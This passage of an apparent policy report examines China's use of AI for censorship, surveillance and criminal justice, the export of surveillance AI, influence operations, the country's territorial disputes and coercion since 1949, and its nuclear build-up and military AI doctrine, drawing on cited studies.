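The newest systems work with language as well as faces. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) wrote *The party’s AI* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that Australia's government founded. They studied procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, and tested Chinese models. They showed the models 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censor pictures as well as text.

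AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which the law requires to police their users. The government has thus created a market in which some of the country's best engineers compete to make censorship cheaper.

The companies still need human censors. More than 100 job advertisements for these roles show that employers want workers who understand politics and culture well enough to catch what the software misses. Chinese internet users have long written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen killings, and they invent new codes once censors learn the old ones. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the companies' dependence on human reviewers.

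The government is also introducing AI at every stage of criminal justice, from policing to prisons. It is urging courts to use AI to draft routine paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek is a major supplier. Ryan and colleagues warn that the courts' use of AI could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. Chinese courts already convict more than 99% of defendants, so AI may change few verdicts. It is more likely to help the courts process people faster and let senior officials see which judges depart from the recommended sentence.

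The clearest evidence of intent is the state's support for AI models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Their declared purpose is to monitor and control what people write and say in those languages, whereas ordinary AI subsidies have many possible motives. DeepSeek and other commercial models are not good enough at Uyghur or Tibetan for effective monitoring, because few customers would pay for better ones, so the state is supporting the development of models that are.

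Fergus Ryan, the report's lead author, went further in an interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, titled *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). His phrase in the title suggests a change from hiding information to replacing it. When a search engine blocks a page, users may notice the gap, but a chatbot can fill it with a fluent official answer. The Moonshot model's answers are partial evidence for his view. The model agreed with the Party's talking points more often in Chinese than in English, but even in Chinese it did not agree with most of them.

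The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for ASPI's report. The funding matters little for the image tests, which others could repeat, but more for the report's broad conclusions about repression. Most of the evidence concerns what agencies are buying and building. Beraja and colleagues measured whether facial recognition reduces unrest, but nobody has yet done this for language models.

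### Could AI make Party rule permanent?

Amodei fears that AI will free dictators from depending on people who might refuse orders. A dictatorship needs people to watch the public, make arrests, and fight any rebellion. It also needs those at the top to stay loyal. So far, AI has taken over only some of the work of watching the public.

Cameras and language models now do part of the work of informers and censors. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits took desk jobs. But police officers still make the arrests, and in Xinjiang officials had to go to the homes of the people the platform listed.

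Soldiers are harder to replace, and dictators have the most to fear from their refusal to obey. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party imprisoned him and found other commanders, who carried out the killings of 4 June. That October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

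East Germany is also the best example for those who reply that surveillance alone has never made a form of government permanent. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. The Stasi knew well how unhappy people were. More information would not have saved the government, which fell because Moscow would not send troops to save it and its own forces did not shoot.

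This reply holds for today's AI but not for the AI that Amodei describes. Every past surveillance state needed people to act on what it learned, so history offers little evidence about a state whose machines could also act. Robots that could hold a hostile city without human soldiers, which no country is known to have, would remove that dependence on people, the check that brought down East Germany.

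Even with robot soldiers, a leader would still be in danger from insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 were removed by members of their own regimes. Street cameras would not have helped most of them. AI could monitor generals and ministers too, but whoever ran that system would be a new threat to the leader. Shih attributes much the same fear to the Party.

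Xi is 73, and having obedient machines would not settle who inherits control of them. A succession struggle could be more dangerous if the winner gained an army that never refused orders. The Party might also change a great deal and still keep power, as it did after 1979, when it let most of Mao's controls on where people could live and work lapse. Xi's record gives little support to some people's hope that a Party with nothing to fear would relax again, since he tightened controls while the country was growing richer and had no organised opposition.

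AI already makes it harder for ordinary people to organise against the Party, and will probably make it harder still, but the evidence does not show that it will make the Party's rule permanent. Whether AI could also protect the Party from its own soldiers and leaders depends on machines that do not yet exist.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI?

The companies that grew on police contracts also sell abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, lists 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. The deals come mostly from company announcements, and the price is known for only about 5% of them. The definition of a deal is also broad enough to include a German company's sale of security equipment for a bridge in southern China.

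Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such pattern. The difference is smaller when measured by the number of deals. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies, and the average mature democracy made 1.6.

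Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when their unrest was one standard deviation higher. There was no such rise in the years before or after the unrest, among mature democracies, or for American surveillance AI. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

Election quality declined in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think that governments tightening political control buy the AI and weaken elections at the same time, and they do not claim that the AI caused the decline. They find a similar but less certain pattern for purchases from the United States. They report that only one of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light buyers. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one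 time in five.

### Demand, or export of a political model?

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED, 2025), a Congress-funded American foundation, urges governments to counter the "diffusion" of China's "data-centric authoritarianism". The word "diffusion" applies whether a political model spreads because rulers want it or because Beijing promotes it.

Most of the evidence suggests that buyers' demand drives the sales. Governments buy when they face unrest, which Beijing does not choose. Beraja and colleagues also found that countries receiving Chinese aid were no more likely to buy, and that Chinese infrastructure investment did not rise with unrest. If Beijing were using its money to install surveillance in friendly countries, one would expect some connection. But the economists could not test whether the Chinese state subsidises the sales, and cheap loans from state banks would be an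 obvious way to do it.

Beijing does help other governments that want to learn its methods. In 2018 the American group Freedom House found that Chinese officials had held training sessions or seminars on managing media and information with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it studied. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper found no evidence that Beijing or the company's headquarters had directed the work.

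China thus willingly sells other governments the tools of repression and trains them in its methods, which harms the people they rule. It is much less clear that Beijing cares what form of government its customers have. A president who survives protests with the help of Chinese cameras may need Huawei to repair them, but can still borrow from Washington or vote against China at the United Nations.

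### Foreign audiences and critics abroad

Chinese operators have also used AI to influence foreign publics, with little success in the cases outsiders have found. In early 2023 the research firm Graphika reported that a pro-Chinese network known as Spamouflage was posting videos with AI-generated newsreaders. None of the videos had more than 300 views. Microsoft reported that a Chinese group posted a probably fake recording of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing a candidate on the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024. YouTube removed it before many people heard it, and Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing strongly opposed, won.

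OpenAI's first detailed report on such campaigns, published in May 2024, described five that the company had found, including a Chinese one. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of reach. A score of 2 means that a campaign posted on several platforms without spreading to real communities.

These examples may understate the danger. Investigators find clumsy campaigns more easily than skilful ones, and the models have improved much since 2024. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents describe software for creating realistic online characters and include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company disputed this account. The documents are evidence of preparation, but not evidence that a campaign reached American voters.

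The Party's efforts against its own critics abroad look more serious. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had described a campaign to silence dissidents overseas, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Human Rights Watch found that Chinese authorities have also pressed Uyghurs living abroad for their addresses and workplaces. Ryan and colleagues report that China wants to use its minority-language monitoring in countries along the Belt and Road. The Party can therefore still reach people who have left China, especially if they have family there.

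For other foreigners the effects are weaker and less direct. Citizens of countries that buy Chinese systems may find it harder to protest, though their own governments choose to buy them. Ryan and colleagues also describe AI that helps Chinese fishing fleets outcompete local boats off West Africa and in the Pacific. This may damage livelihoods but involves no political control.

This record is mainly evidence about domination at home, where the Party has already used surveillance technology against millions of people who cannot vote it out or sue it. Some foreign governments have willingly adopted its methods, but in none of these cases did Beijing use AI to make a foreign government obey. Beijing's use of trade pressure and armed force, covered in "Borders, wars and coercion since 1949", is a much better guide to how it treats governments that resist.

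## Borders, wars and coercion since 1949

The People's Republic of China began in 1949 with vague borders on almost every side. It has since settled most of them, usually by accepting less than half of the disputed land. It has also fought in Korea, attacked India and Vietnam, and armed communist rebels in South-East Asia. It has not fought a war since 1979, but since about 2007 it has put growing pressure on the Philippines, Taiwan and trading partners that displease it.

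### Twenty-three territorial disputes

M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed 23 Chinese disputes over land and islands in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005). China offered a substantial compromise in 17 of them. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel, 2008) covers the same disputes and finds that China used force in six. The two groups overlap, because China both fought and compromised over its borders with India and Vietnam and over the eastern part of its border with Russia.

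| Type of dispute | Number | Compromise offered | Force used | Separate uses of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land frontiers | 16 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 23 | 17 | 6 | 16 |

China made some large concessions, accepting 4% of the land it disputed with Tajikistan in the Pamir mountains, 6% with Nepal and 18% with Burma.

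Fravel attributes the concessions to trouble at home. A leader usually risks little by leaving a dispute unresolved, but he can lose his job for giving up land. Ethnic minorities live along most of China's land borders, however, and when they rebel, neighboring countries can shelter the rebels or shut them out. This gave Chinese leaders a reason to trade land for help. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, they settled with Burma and Nepal. During the crisis after Mao's Great Leap Forward, they settled with North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. They settled with Laos and the Soviet Union after the Tiananmen protests, and with three new Central Asian states during the unrest in Xinjiang in the 1990s.

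China's motive for compromising was not always benign, since its neighbours' help often made repression easier. If Fravel is right, the fears of AI-driven repression at home and coercion abroad are also connected, because a Party that surveillance had made safe from rebellion would lose one of its main historical reasons for making concessions to its neighbours.

The 17 compromises are a poor guide to the remaining disputes. By 2005 China had settled 17 of the 23 disputes, including those over Hong Kong and Macao, which Britain and Portugal agreed to return. It had used force in only two of the settled disputes, but in four of the six that were still open: Taiwan, the Indian border, and the Paracel and Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The other two were with Japan over the Senkaku Islands and with Bhutan.

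Fravel argues that China fights when it believes it is losing a dispute. A government's position depends on how much of the disputed land it holds and how much military power it can use there. When an opponent builds roads, moves in troops or finds an ally, waiting can look worse than fighting. In July 1954, as Washington and Taipei discussed a defence treaty, Mao told the Politburo that failing to act on Taiwan would be "a serious political mistake". In September his army began shelling Jinmen, a Taiwan-held island just off the Chinese coast. Washington and Taipei still signed the treaty that December.

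On land, China used force only against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, which had armies strong enough to challenge it, and not against much weaker neighbours. By Fravel's rough estimate, China seized less than 3% of the land it disputed.

He counts blockades, raids, clashes, wars and the occupation of territory if China committed at least a battalion (several hundred soldiers) or the naval equivalent. Smaller clashes count only if China seized land. He leaves out China's two bloodiest foreign wars because Korea was never one of China's territorial disputes and the purpose of the 1979 invasion of Vietnam was not territorial.

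### Comparing China with other major powers

*China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (Johnston 1998) covers conflicts of every kind and compares China with other major powers. It uses data from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to record conflicts between states since 1816.

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* defines a dispute as a set of related incidents in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses force against another's government, forces, property or territory. In the version Johnston used, researchers chose each state's most serious action from a numbered list of 21 and gave it a hostility level from 1 (no military response) to 5 (war). Johnston measured violence by multiplying the action's number by its hostility level. A threat to blockade scores 4 (2 × 2), a show of warships 27 (9 × 3), a clash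 68 (17 × 4) and a full war 105 (21 × 5). The scale is arbitrary, but it ranks fighting above threats and shows of force.

During the Cold War, China was involved in more disputes than any other major power except the United States. China's disputes were also more violent than the major-power average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, while American disputes were less violent than average. Johnston warns that these figures don't make China the world's second most aggressive power, because a dispute is counted no matter who started it. In the early 1990s, China's rate fell below that of every other major power, though China had only three disputes in those years.

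The project's data now run to 2014, so they don't cover the 2020 clash with India or the recent pressure on Taiwan. They also leave out much of what China has done at sea, such as building artificial islands, because it involved no explicit threat or use of force.

### Korea, India and Vietnam

Mao agreed in advance to North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. In October, as American-led forces approached the Chinese border, he sent in hundreds of thousands of troops, who drove them back. The 1953 armistice left Korea divided close to where the war had begun, and the last Chinese troops went home in 1958. Johnston notes that newer documents cast doubt on the view that others had dragged a reluctant China into the war.

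China's 1962 war with India grew out of a disputed Himalayan border and China's suspicion that India was encouraging resistance in Tibet. India had been setting up posts on land that China claimed. China attacked in October, routed the Indian army, declared a ceasefire after a month and withdrew from most of the land it had overrun. It kept Aksai Chin, a high desert where it had built a road between Xinjiang and Tibet.

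In February 1979 Deng Xiaoping sent more than 200,000 troops into Vietnam, which had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and overthrown the Khmer Rouge, China's murderous allies in Cambodia. The Chinese army took several border towns, suffered heavy casualties and left within a month. Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years.

In each case Beijing feared a hostile power near its border, and its troops withdrew without annexing the country they had entered. But these leaders took enormous risks. They fought the United States in 1950, when China had no nuclear weapons, and in 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a patrol of the nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

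### Has China ever attacked or subverted a distant country?

Panickssery bases much of his case on two historical claims that are false as he states them. He says that China has never in its history attacked a country it does not border, and that it has never tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert or manipulative means.

In about 1411 the Ming admiral Zheng He fought a ruler in Sri Lanka, captured him and took him to China. The emperor later freed him but had someone else chosen to replace him. Chinese records say that the ruler attacked the fleet first, but the fleet was thousands of kilometres from China. The Yuan dynasty, which official Chinese history treats as Chinese although its rulers were Mongols, also sent fleets against Japan and Java.

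The assertion is closer to the truth for the People's Republic. All its land wars have been in neighbouring countries. At sea, it seized part of the Paracel Islands in 1974 from South Vietnam, which had no land border with China, and in 1994 it occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims.

The claim about subversion is even less accurate. China trained and armed the Burmese communists who crossed the border from Yunnan in 1968, with Chinese volunteers in their ranks, and went on to hold a large area of north-eastern Burma. It also trained and supplied communist guerrillas in Thailand and hosted their radio station. Chin Peng, who led the communist insurgency in Malaya, lived in Beijing from 1961, and his party broadcast from Hunan until 1981. All three movements wanted to overthrow their governments, and neither Thailand nor Malaya borders China.

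These campaigns also count against Panickssery's view that China has little history of ideological crusading. Mao's government was poor and isolated, yet it spent money and damaged its relations with the region to spread revolution. Deng wound the campaigns down from the late 1970s because he wanted trade and needed South-East Asian partners against Vietnam. It is reassuring that China gave up subversion as it began to grow richer, but the reversal also shows how much a single change of leadership can alter Chinese policy.

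One of Panickssery's readers proposed a narrower claim, that the People's Republic has never invaded a sovereign state to annex it, take undisputed land or install a puppet government. The record supports this claim much better, although the Burmese campaign is nearly an exception.

A country can expand by attacking only its neighbours. The Mongols built their empire one neighbour at a time, and Russia reached the Pacific in much the same way. If China were following that path, we would expect it to take land from weak neighbours, keep it, and then make claims on the countries beyond. Tibet fits this description. The PLA defeated its small army in 1950, after Tibet had governed itself for almost forty years, though no major power recognised its independence.

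Most of what China has done since then does not fit. It gave the best terms to some of its weakest neighbours, and MIT Center for International Studies' *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors’ territorial integrity* reported in 2020 that China had not reopened any of its border treaties. Bhutan, however, has no final border treaty with China, which has built villages on land that Bhutan claims. In 2020 China also described a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan as disputed, although the area had not featured in decades of border talks.

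### The South China Sea and the Himalayas

China claims most of the South China Sea, including reefs and islands that Vietnam, the Philippines and others also claim. Andrew Chubb's *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes* tracks China's conduct there from 1970 to 2015. It uses internal Chinese chronologies and agency yearbooks as well as press reports, because foreign journalists once paid little attention to the area. In *What the numbers can (and can’t) tell us*, published by 9DASHLINE, Chubb sorts 132 changes in Chinese behaviour into statements, administrative acts such as patrols, coercion (threatening or punishing rivals), and force.

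*China's Grey Zone Strategy*, a paper from the Singaporean institute RSIS that draws on the same data, reports that China advanced its position at its neighbours' expense in all but four years of that period. Chubb finds surges in 1973, 1987, 1992 and 2007. Regular coercion began only in 2007, five years before Xi took power, and Chubb traces it to decisions in the late 1990s to build up the ships and agencies needed to police these waters.

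This delay shows why it is risky to infer aims from recent conduct. Zhang (2019) finds that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s but no coercion of any kind from 2000 to 2006. In 2005, China would have seemed to be growing more relaxed, although it was already preparing the later pressure.

Chubb and Fravel also disagree about what prompts China to act. Chubb thinks the surges of 1973, 1987 and 1992 were largely opportunistic, with Beijing moving when the international situation favoured it. Fravel thinks China seized part of the Paracels in 1974 because its position there was getting worse. If China gained a lead in AI, Fravel's account implies that it would feel less need to fight, while Chubb's implies that it would see an opportunity to act.

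Power alone does not explain when China uses force. Chubb points out in *Continuity and Change* (E-International Relations) that China used force against Vietnam in 1974 and 1988, when it was much weaker than today. Zhang finds that China has mostly avoided military coercion since 2007, although its navy has improved enormously.

China has still taken a lot without firing a shot. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratlys, where it was turning reefs into islands. Within three years it had military runways there and, by American accounts, missiles. In June 2024 the Chinese coastguard rammed a Philippine boat and injured several sailors. *Pole Positioning* (Carr and Köhler, 2025) describes this as part of a new level of provocation. In August 2025 a Chinese warship and a Chinese coastguard ship collided while chasing another Philippine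 vessel.

The clash with India in June 2020 was deadlier. Chinese troops had moved forward at several points along the disputed border, where India was improving its roads. Soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley because earlier agreements restricted the use of firearms. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China acknowledged the deaths of four of its soldiers. The two governments agreed on new patrol arrangements in October 2024.

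The causes of the clash fit Fravel's theory, since road building is one of the actions he expects to provoke force. He gives a similar account of the Senkakus in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (2016), which says that China kept the dispute quiet until 2010, then escalated after Japan detained a Chinese fishing vessel and, in 2012, bought three of the islands. But the theory makes it easy to excuse too much, because in any contest over land almost every move by one side weakens the other. Andrew Taffer argued in the Yale Journal of International Affairs that China's newer conduct was reason to re-examine Fravel's account. Fravel himself wrote in *Things Fall Apart* (2015) that China's good relations with its neighbours were unravelling as it pressed its maritime claims.

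### Taiwan

China has increased military pressure on Taiwan faster than on anyone else. In 1995 and 1996, China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan to influence the island's first direct presidential election, and voters moved towards the candidate China disliked. In August 2022, China fired missiles over the island after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Chinese military flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, which extends beyond its airspace, rose from about 380 in 2020 to more than 3,000 in 2024.

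China's military exercises around Taiwan now resemble preparations for a blockade. Carr and Köhler report that in October 2024 Chinese forces practised closing ports and attacking targets on land. At the end of December 2025, less than two weeks after Washington announced an arms package worth about $11 billion, Chinese forces surrounded the island again. They fired rockets that, by Taiwan's account, landed closer than ever. Chan observes that air operations often intensify after events that Beijing thinks weaken its claim to Taiwan. Taiwan and its supporters respond by arming further.

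Analysts who agree on these facts still draw opposite conclusions. Kang and his colleagues argue that Taiwan is an old and specific claim, so even an invasion would be little evidence of China's intentions towards Japan or Australia. Their argument has some merit, because China has compromised on every land frontier but has never offered a compromise over Taiwan. It evidently distinguishes what it considers its homeland from everything else.

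Their critics, in the letters by Doshi and colleagues, worry more about the worldwide damage a war would do. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those that train American AI models. Conquering it would put Chinese forces close to Japan's southern islands and might persuade other Asian governments that American protection was worthless. A government willing to accept those consequences, and perhaps a war with the United States, would be dangerous even if it wanted nothing more.

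Both sides can be right, because one is describing how large China's aims are and the other how much harm China would do to others in pursuing them. They disagree about what China would do after a victory. Kang's view implies that it would be satisfied, but the leadership could also conclude that force works. Chubb's evidence of opportunism at sea makes that a reasonable fear.

### Trade as a weapon

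China uses economic pressure against countries its armed forces could not easily reach. When a Norwegian committee gave the Nobel Peace Prize to the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo in 2010, China froze relations with Norway and obstructed its salmon exports. In 2020 it blocked Australian barley, wine and coal after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. In 2021 it blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan use its own name for an office there.

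The results have been mixed. Norway promised in 2016 not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests". Australia found other customers and kept its policies, and Beijing had dropped most of the restrictions by the end of 2024. *Calculating bully* (Zhang 2018) finds that Chinese coercion since 1990 has been selective and mostly non-military, and that China does not punish every country that offends it in the same way.

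Most of the demands concern Taiwan, Tibet, disputed waters or criticism of the Party. Some reach further into other countries' affairs. In November 2020 Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including hostile press coverage and government funding for a think tank.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and weapons, are China's strongest tool of economic coercion. China mines 60% of the world's supply and processes nearly 90%, according to Carr and Köhler. In 2010, during the dispute over the detained fishing vessel, Japanese buyers reported that shipments had stopped. In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign car factories soon had to halt production. In October it extended the controls to products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi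 met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended some of its own export restrictions.

Beijing was retaliating, and the United States had restricted chips in much the same way. But the episode showed that China can hurt even the strongest country and will do so when it feels threatened. China restricted exports again in January 2026, banning the sale of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces after Japan's prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten her country's survival. Governments that came to depend on Chinese AI services would have reason to expect similar restrictions in a dispute over Taiwan.

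### Have the aims changed, or only the means?

Chan is mostly right that China's core goals have hardly changed since 1949, but the government that armed guerrillas in Malaya had an aim that today's government does not appear to share. China's aims at sea, by contrast, have grown. According to Chubb, Beijing's ambition to administer the waters around its coast, rather than just own the islands, developed from the 1970s onwards alongside the international law of the sea.

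The means have changed more. Mao's China shelled islands and sent armies across borders, while Xi's sends coastguard ships, stages military exercises and withholds rare-earth magnets. China is clearly more willing to take risks than it was in 2005, but more cautious than it was in 1950, 1962 or 1969. Apart from the fighting at Galwan, it has had no deadly clash with another state's forces since its naval battle with Vietnam in 1988.

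### What to expect at China's present strength

Restraint is evidence of limited aims only where China could have taken more. China was far stronger than Nepal, Laos or Tajikistan when it settled its borders with them, so its moderation there is real evidence, even if those countries had powerful friends. It has never had the ships and bases to invade France or Brazil, so the fact that it hasn't tried is almost no evidence.

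Countries with no territorial dispute with China should therefore expect trade pressure over particular policies rather than invasion or an attempt to replace their governments. Neighbours with settled land borders have been fairly safe for decades. The Philippines, Vietnam and Japan can expect patrols, collisions and slow losses of control at sea, and some risk that an accident leads to shooting. China would most likely use any modest advantage it gained from AI in these same disputes.

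Taiwan is the hardest case to predict. *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study from the US military's National Defense University, finds that Beijing consistently tried to avoid fighting the United States in crises after the Korean War, but warns that this may not hold for Taiwan. Carr and Köhler cite American concerns that Xi wants his forces to be able to take the island by 2027, but note that those forces have almost no combat experience. Even if they were able to invade, Beijing might not choose to. If Fravel is right, it is most likely to attack when it thinks the island is slipping away for good, for example because Taiwan has declared independence or the United States has stationed large forces there.

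China would give reason to expect worse if, for example, it reopened a border treaty it had signed, seized land from a weak neighbour that had not challenged it, or used trade to decide who governs a distant country. "What a decisive lead would change: theory, scenarios and simulation games" considers whether overwhelming power would make such actions likely.

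## Nuclear policy and military AI

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive weapons it has ever had, so its record with them is the nearest precedent for how it might handle very powerful AI. The precedent is imperfect, because the United States and the Soviet Union always had many more bombs than China, while the warnings about AI concern a China that is ahead in AI. But most of China's neighbours had no bomb, and China could have built a much larger arsenal than it did.

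### Why the arsenal stayed small

On the day of the test, the government promised that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. It repeated this no-first-use pledge in a white paper in late 2025. The United States has never made such a promise.

Mao decided to build the bomb in 1955, after American officials hinted at nuclear strikes over Korea and Taiwan. He thought a few bombs would protect China from such threats. In 2010 Fravel and Evan Medeiros, another American specialist on China, argued that Mao and Deng saw little use for nuclear weapons beyond deterring a nuclear attack or nuclear blackmail, and believed that being able to hit back at all was enough for that. As late as 2000, China had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States.

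Poverty and political turmoil also kept the arsenal small, but they don't explain why it stayed small after about 2000. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has made little plutonium for weapons since the early 1990s. Yet its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium were enough to double the arsenal in the past five years, and may be enough for about 1,000 warheads. China therefore had enough material for decades to build several times as many warheads as it did. In 1984 American intelligence predicted that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

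China also stored nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, and apparently still does. Unlike a promise not to strike first, this practice slows any Chinese attack and leaves the force more exposed to a surprise strike. Because China accepted these disadvantages, the practice is one of the more credible signs of restraint in its record.

China's no-first-use promise may have exceptions. Kristensen and colleagues write that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Party's survival.

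### The build-up since 2020

The arsenal has roughly tripled in six years. Erickson (2025) calls this part of the world's fastest nuclear build-up.

| Source | Warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| Pentagon, 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| Pentagon, 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| Pentagon, 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
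| Pentagon, 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| Kristensen and colleagues, 2026 | About 620 | Pentagon's path feasible but uncertain |

According to the Pentagon's latest report, China's warhead production slowed in 2024. To reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, close to its pace between 2020 and 2024. The United States has around 3,700 warheads and Russia 4,300, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

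The independent estimate depends partly on the Pentagon's. China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in its northern deserts, and the Pentagon says it has probably loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, and they can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to these silos. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues instead that the Pentagon has a record of underestimating China. He quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces, who said China had "outpaced every previous estimate".

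China has barely acknowledged the silos, and since 2017 it has not reported its stocks of separated civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denied. International monitors had recorded two very small tremors near the test site on the day of the alleged test but could not identify the cause. No treaty limits China's arsenal, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. KJZZ reported that when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met that November, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

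### Launching on a warning

For decades China planned to survive a nuclear first strike and retaliate with whatever it had left, much of it hidden in mountain tunnels. The Pentagon believes that China now wants to be able to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air, which Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike". A missile fired from the United States would take about half an hour to reach China.

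The evidence for launch on warning includes the silos, whose missiles can launch quickly, and probably five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a drill in November 2021, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the battalion may not have had a nuclear role, and that China could use all this equipment without changing its policy. The United States and Russia have also long been able to launch on warning.

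A government that launched on a false alarm would unintentionally break a promise of no first use. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more. Such judgement is harder in a crisis. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given period. In peacetime, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 10,000, about 99% of alarms would be false. In a war over Taiwan, if the chance of an attack were 5%, 84% of alarms would be real, so a leader would have good reason to believe a warning even though about one in six would be false.

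### Protection or permission?

A larger arsenal may simply protect China's ability to retaliate. In about 2020 China had roughly 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. If an American first strike destroyed 90% of them, the ten that remained might face 44 American interceptors, enough to fire four at each incoming warhead. With today's 475 launchers, and assuming China had loaded them all, the same strike would leave about 47, too many for those defences. Empty silos also help, because an attacker cannot be sure which silos are empty. Kristensen and colleagues add that the new silos are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

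Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's policy chief, saw a more aggressive purpose. The South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions* quotes him as saying that the build-up was designed to "coerce unification of Taiwan if necessary" and to project power beyond the chain of islands off China's coast. Even without an explicit threat, Washington might hesitate to defend Taiwan if it could no longer hope to disarm China, and Beijing could then use its conventional forces more freely.

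These explanations overlap, because the arsenal that protects China from American nuclear threats would also protect it during an attack on Taiwan. Evidence that China is building smaller weapons would help distinguish them. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads below 10 kilotons, weaker than the Hiroshima bomb, for accurate regional missiles. Such warheads add little to China's ability to retaliate against American cities but would suit a limited strike on a base or fleet. New plutonium production would also be relevant evidence, since China would need it to build far more than 1,000 warheads. Two reactors under construction on the coast could supply the plutonium, though China says they are civilian.

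Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. China's build-up is therefore poor evidence of a plan to dominate the world, but it gives Taiwan and Japan more reason to worry than its smaller arsenal did.

### What the PLA expects from AI

Chinese military writers describe a progression from mechanised forces to "informatized" ones, which depend on networks and data, and then to "intelligentized" ones, which depend on AI. Xi told the PLA to speed up the last step in 2017. A general who was then on the Central Military Commission's staff called it a rare chance to "overtake on the curve". The PLA has published no official account of how intelligentized warfare would work.

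The PLA broadly aims to win by paralysing its enemy. Satellites, drones and underwater sensors would collect data, and software would combine it into a single picture. AI would then identify what the enemy most depends on, such as a radar station or a headquarters, and recommend how to hit it. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, finds that Chinese writers expect officers and machines to routinely make decisions together. Kania (2025) notes that the PLA sees the use of AI in command as an opportunity to challenge American and NATO military dominance.

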